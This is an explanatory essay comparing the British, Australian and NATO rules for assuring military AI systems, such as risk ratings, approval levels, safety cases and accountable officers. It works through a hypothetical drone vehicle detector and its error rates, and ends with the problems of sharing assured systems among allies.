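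The directive covers software that recognises objects in surveillance footage and software that supports decisions, so it covers the vehicle detector. The Pentagon's senior weapons review does not apply to the same detector because a person makes the final choice, but a British team would still have to follow the directive.

The team assesses ethical risks at the start of a project and whenever the project changes enough to alter them. It combines impact and likelihood into one rating, which determines who must approve the system.

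| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body for the whole department, such as its investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

The rating is for residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. If the drone team assumes that operators will catch nearly all the wrong marks, it might rate the risk as moderate, and the Army could approve the project itself. If operators actually accept many of them, the decision probably belongs at a higher level. But nobody will know how many they accept until testers have watched them at work, long after the first rating. The ministry does require teams to manage risk throughout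 a system's life, so a later trial could send the project to a higher level for approval.

The directive deals with harm more carefully than the American toolkit does. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes harmful effects from a weapon's intended military effects, so a system does not fail merely because it helps hurt an enemy. A team must identify everyone the system affects, including "targets of military action", and assess the impact on each group. The drone team would therefore have to assess the impact on the launcher crew, although the directive gives no method for weighing the crew's lives against anyone else's.

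The ministry requires development or deployment to halt if severe harm is occurring or there are catastrophic risks. It also requires units to stop using a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. However, it doesn't say who must order the halt. A test specialist who discovered that the detector marks 13% of water tankers as launchers would know that the duty to halt exists but might not know who is responsible for it.

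In the UK, each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. By October 2025, 17 organisations had named an officer, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers make sure that their organisation has procedures for passing serious risks upwards. They also make sure it has procedures for testing, certifying and deploying systems, but they don't do this work themselves.

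### Safety cases and the "military delta"

The ministry told its organisations to adapt their existing procedures instead of creating duplicates, so most of the technical work goes through the safety system that Britain already had. Engineers analyse the hazards that AI introduces and pass any new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. Those hazards then go into the existing safety case. The drone's safety case might have covered engine failure and collisions in the air, and would now also have to cover wrongly marked tankers. The problem is then permanently recorded in a document that safety officials already read, rather than in a toolkit PDF on a team's own computer. This approach also depends on those officials challenging what they read, which their predecessors failed to do with the Nimrod.

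Under the directive, programmes should adopt civil standards where possible and use military ones for what the UK Ministry of Defence calls the "military delta", the difference between civilian and military needs. If the Army bought a civilian delivery drone to carry supplies, the programme team would have to identify how a war zone differs from a suburb, for example in the risk of jamming, and test how much worse the drone performs there.

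The ministry suggests that performance targets might require a new system to be "globally at least equivalent" to whatever it replaces or assists. This is a sensible standard for a detector, since operators also make mistakes without one, but an overall comparison can hide a new danger. Suppose operators without the software wrongly report three civilian vehicles a day, spread evenly over traffic that is 2% tankers. They would wrongly report a tanker about once every 17 days. With the software, they make only two false reports a day, but one of them is a tanker. The new system would meet the overall standard even though it is about 17 times as dangerous for tanker drivers.

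### What Britain can show so far

In its October 2025 report, the UK Ministry of Defence said its implementation was at a "formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority said they were not yet using AI. All the officers reported a shortage of qualified people. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the report suggests using model cards and a supplier questionnaire from the civilian science ministry when buying AI. It doesn't name any system that was redesigned, delayed or stopped because of the directive. The ministry was reporting on itself, so it had good reason to include such a case if it had one it could publish.

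According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), the ministry's ethics panel includes outside academics and critics, and the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency briefed it on their early efforts. The minutes also include the remark that "Responsible AI is not free", with training and technical assurance among the costs. By September the ministry had finished a toolkit for managing ethical risks, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). The ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record that members discussed an updated policy document and suggested case studies that would show who makes the decisions.

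Case studies would help, because the public still cannot read the most important part of the guidance, the ethical risk assessment toolkit. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory, lists the toolkit as unavailable to the general public. Outsiders can find out who must approve a "severe" risk, but not how a team decides that a risk is severe. Suppliers have a little more guidance, since the Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners that follows the life cycle of a system, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

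### Australia: from a workshop to a policy

Australia's method came out of a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes how participants posted claims about military AI on an online platform and added evidence for or against each other's. The organisers posted the initial claims, which they adapted from the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a civilian document. They sorted the results under five questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions. The report represents the participants' views and is not official policy.

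It offers three tools. The six-item checklist asks a team to describe the military setting, the decisions that the AI supports, how the AI works with its operators and resists misuse, and the ethical framework it has chosen, as well as to bring in experts and test the system. The risk matrix gives each problem an action, a deadline, a responsible person and a status. One column asks for the risk to "the project objectives" if the team ignores the problem. That is an odd measure for an ethics tool, because wrongly marking a lorry as a target could kill its driver even if it posed little risk to the project.

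The third tool is a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which the contractor would write for larger projects whose ethical risk exceeds a level the report doesn't specify. For the drone, the contractor would have to name its legal and ethical experts, set the design milestones at which it will run legal and ethical tests, and explain how it will supervise subcontractors. The plan would also feed into the legal review that Article 36 requires. This tool could have the most force of the three, since a buyer can withhold payment from a contractor that ignores its contract. But Devitt and colleagues published it only as a draft for comment.

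When the Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the method, the Air Force's head of capability suggested applying it to the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed ones. In a case study, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) describe the best-documented use, which is on Athena AI, a program closer to the vehicle detector. Athena AI looks for people and objects that a commander may not attack, including non-combatants, people who show signs of surrender or injury, and anything marked with a protected symbol such as a red cross, and alerts the operator.

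The team began with difficult scenarios written by a former military lawyer. Workshops with philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then produced a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months. Engineers also used the Data Ethics Canvas, a civilian worksheet from the Open Data Institute, to ask what would happen if the system mislabelled something. They added the risks they found to the matrix and reviewed them at every milestone. According to Roberson and colleagues, this work led to changes in the AI's training.

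This is rare public evidence that such tools changed a design, but insiders wrote it, and some of the method's tools came out of the Athena project. The paper gives no error rates, which are especially important here because Athena's most dangerous error is failing to warn about a protected person or object. If it recognised 95% of them, it would give no warning for 10 out of every 200. An operator who had learned to rely on the alerts might take the absence of one as permission to attack.

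*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal application of the checklist. It applied parts of the checklist to an imagined command system with which one person could direct many uncrewed vehicles. The work took the equivalent of one person working full-time for three months, while the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had suggested 6 to 18 hours for its own three worksheets. It exposed gaps in Australia's policies on accountability, training and data, and produced seven scenarios for designers to consider. Users of the method also needed clearer definitions and more help in deciding which of its 20 topics mattered to them. A busy drone team would probably not spend three months on this, but a department could do it once for each type of system.

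The Australian Department of Defence later set official rules in its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which Cyber Daily reported on 19 March in *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026). The policy requires every use of AI to be lawful, follow principles adapted from the government's civilian ones, and have controls proportionate to its risks.

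The strongest feature of the Australian Department of Defence's policy is the Accountable Officer, a named official who answers for a system at its current stage. Before handing the system over, this officer must record and accept its risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the next officer. If the detector moved from the engineers to a squadron without anyone mentioning tankers, investigators would know who should have mentioned them. But the policy does not set out levels of approval like Britain's, or say when an officer must stop a system. Its list of related documents also omits the 2020 method, so it is unclear whether teams should still use the checklist, matrix and plan.

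### NATO: principles without a certificate

NATO members have accepted six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Apart from lawfulness, these closely match the Pentagon's five principles. In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO also committed to assessing risks or impacts before deploying AI, and planned test centres that would develop good practice for its members.

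In October 2022, NATO defence ministers created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each country appoints one member, according to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*. The board's first large task was a certification standard that companies and institutions could use to check new projects against the principles. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the completion date, but the British ministry wrote in November 2024 that the board was still developing the standard. NATO does not appear to have published a finished version by early December 2026, though it may have circulated one among its members.

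A certificate needs an agreed pass mark, and even the American services have not agreed on one among themselves. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO said it wanted assessment templates, review processes and the main elements of a shared testing system. Templates are less ambitious than a certificate but easier to agree on. A working group at the European Defence Agency took a similar approach in *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a guideline on assessing the security and safety risks of military AI.

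### When allies use each other's systems

If a British unit borrows the American vehicle detector for a joint operation, then under JSP 936 its Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that the detector meets British policy and must provide a statement of ethical assurance. The rule is weaker when Britain gives its own AI to an ally, because the officer only "should" check, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with British policy. This is realistic, since Britain cannot supervise an American squadron, but it leaves most of the checking to the receiving country.

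American test results may not show whether software is accurate enough for a British mission. If American testers spread 299 civilian vehicles over six conditions and the software made no errors, the test supports an error rate below 1% on average, but only below about 6% for farmland at night. A British unit that will fly only over farmland at night has to allow for up to 120 wrong marks a day among 2,000 civilian vehicles, rather than the maximum of 20 suggested by the average. The British officer could reasonably refuse the software for this mission even though the Americans accepted it for theirs.

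Assurance is harder when each country supplies one part of the process. American software might mark a vehicle, a British operator check it and an Australian commander decide what to do. Suppose the software makes 20 wrong marks a day. If American operators accepted 5% of them but British operators, who were trained differently, accept 20%, the commander gets four false reports a day instead of one. Both countries' test results would be correct, but neither would measure how the combination performs. Somebody has to test the three parts together, and none of the three countries' own rules makes clear who.

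Allies have combined their software before. Gaetjens and colleagues modelled their imagined system on a testbed that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia built together. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used it to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. One of its modules checked mission plans against operating policies, such as rules for sharing airspace, and its designers could add others. Each country might use such a module to enforce its own limits, for example by hiding the detector's marks from British operators at night. This would work for limits that engineers can express in code, such as a place or a time, but not for a judgement about proportionality.

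Sharing a complete assurance case would not guarantee agreement either. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that participants in a German civilian project on auditing AI found it difficult to set objective criteria for accepting a case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict, but even the guidelines for structuring a case vary. The paper also raises the possibility of dividing a case into modules and hiding the inner part of one to protect a company's secrets. Allies could do the same with classified evidence. The Americans might share the claim that they had tested the detector against camouflage, but not the netting pattern that defeats it. The British would then have to trust the part of the argument that an enemy is most likely to exploit, without being able to check it.

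Software updates add another difficulty. If the Americans install a new version every month and the British take three months to review each one, the two forces will usually have different versions. The same lorry could then appear as a possible launcher on one force's screens and as an ordinary vehicle on the other's.

A shared toolkit would help with the paperwork. The Pentagon was developing versions of its own toolkit for other agencies and for allies in late 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, but it is unclear whether the work continued after the change of administration. Allies might gain more from agreeing to exchange the raw results: how many vehicles testers used in each condition, how many errors the software and the operators made, and which version they tested. Each country could then apply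 its own limit without repeating every flight. A certificate marked only "passed" would omit the figures a British officer needs for farmland at night.

Withdrawing a shared system is harder than accepting one. If Britain stopped using the detector after a strike on a tanker, American drones could still use it and send the resulting map marks to a British headquarters. The UK Ministry of Defence recognises that allies may share the outputs of AI as well as the software, but its rule on foreign systems refers to AI and "related data", and it is unclear whether a mark on a map counts as either. Labelling each mark with the software and version that produced it would at least let the British commander know which ones to doubt.
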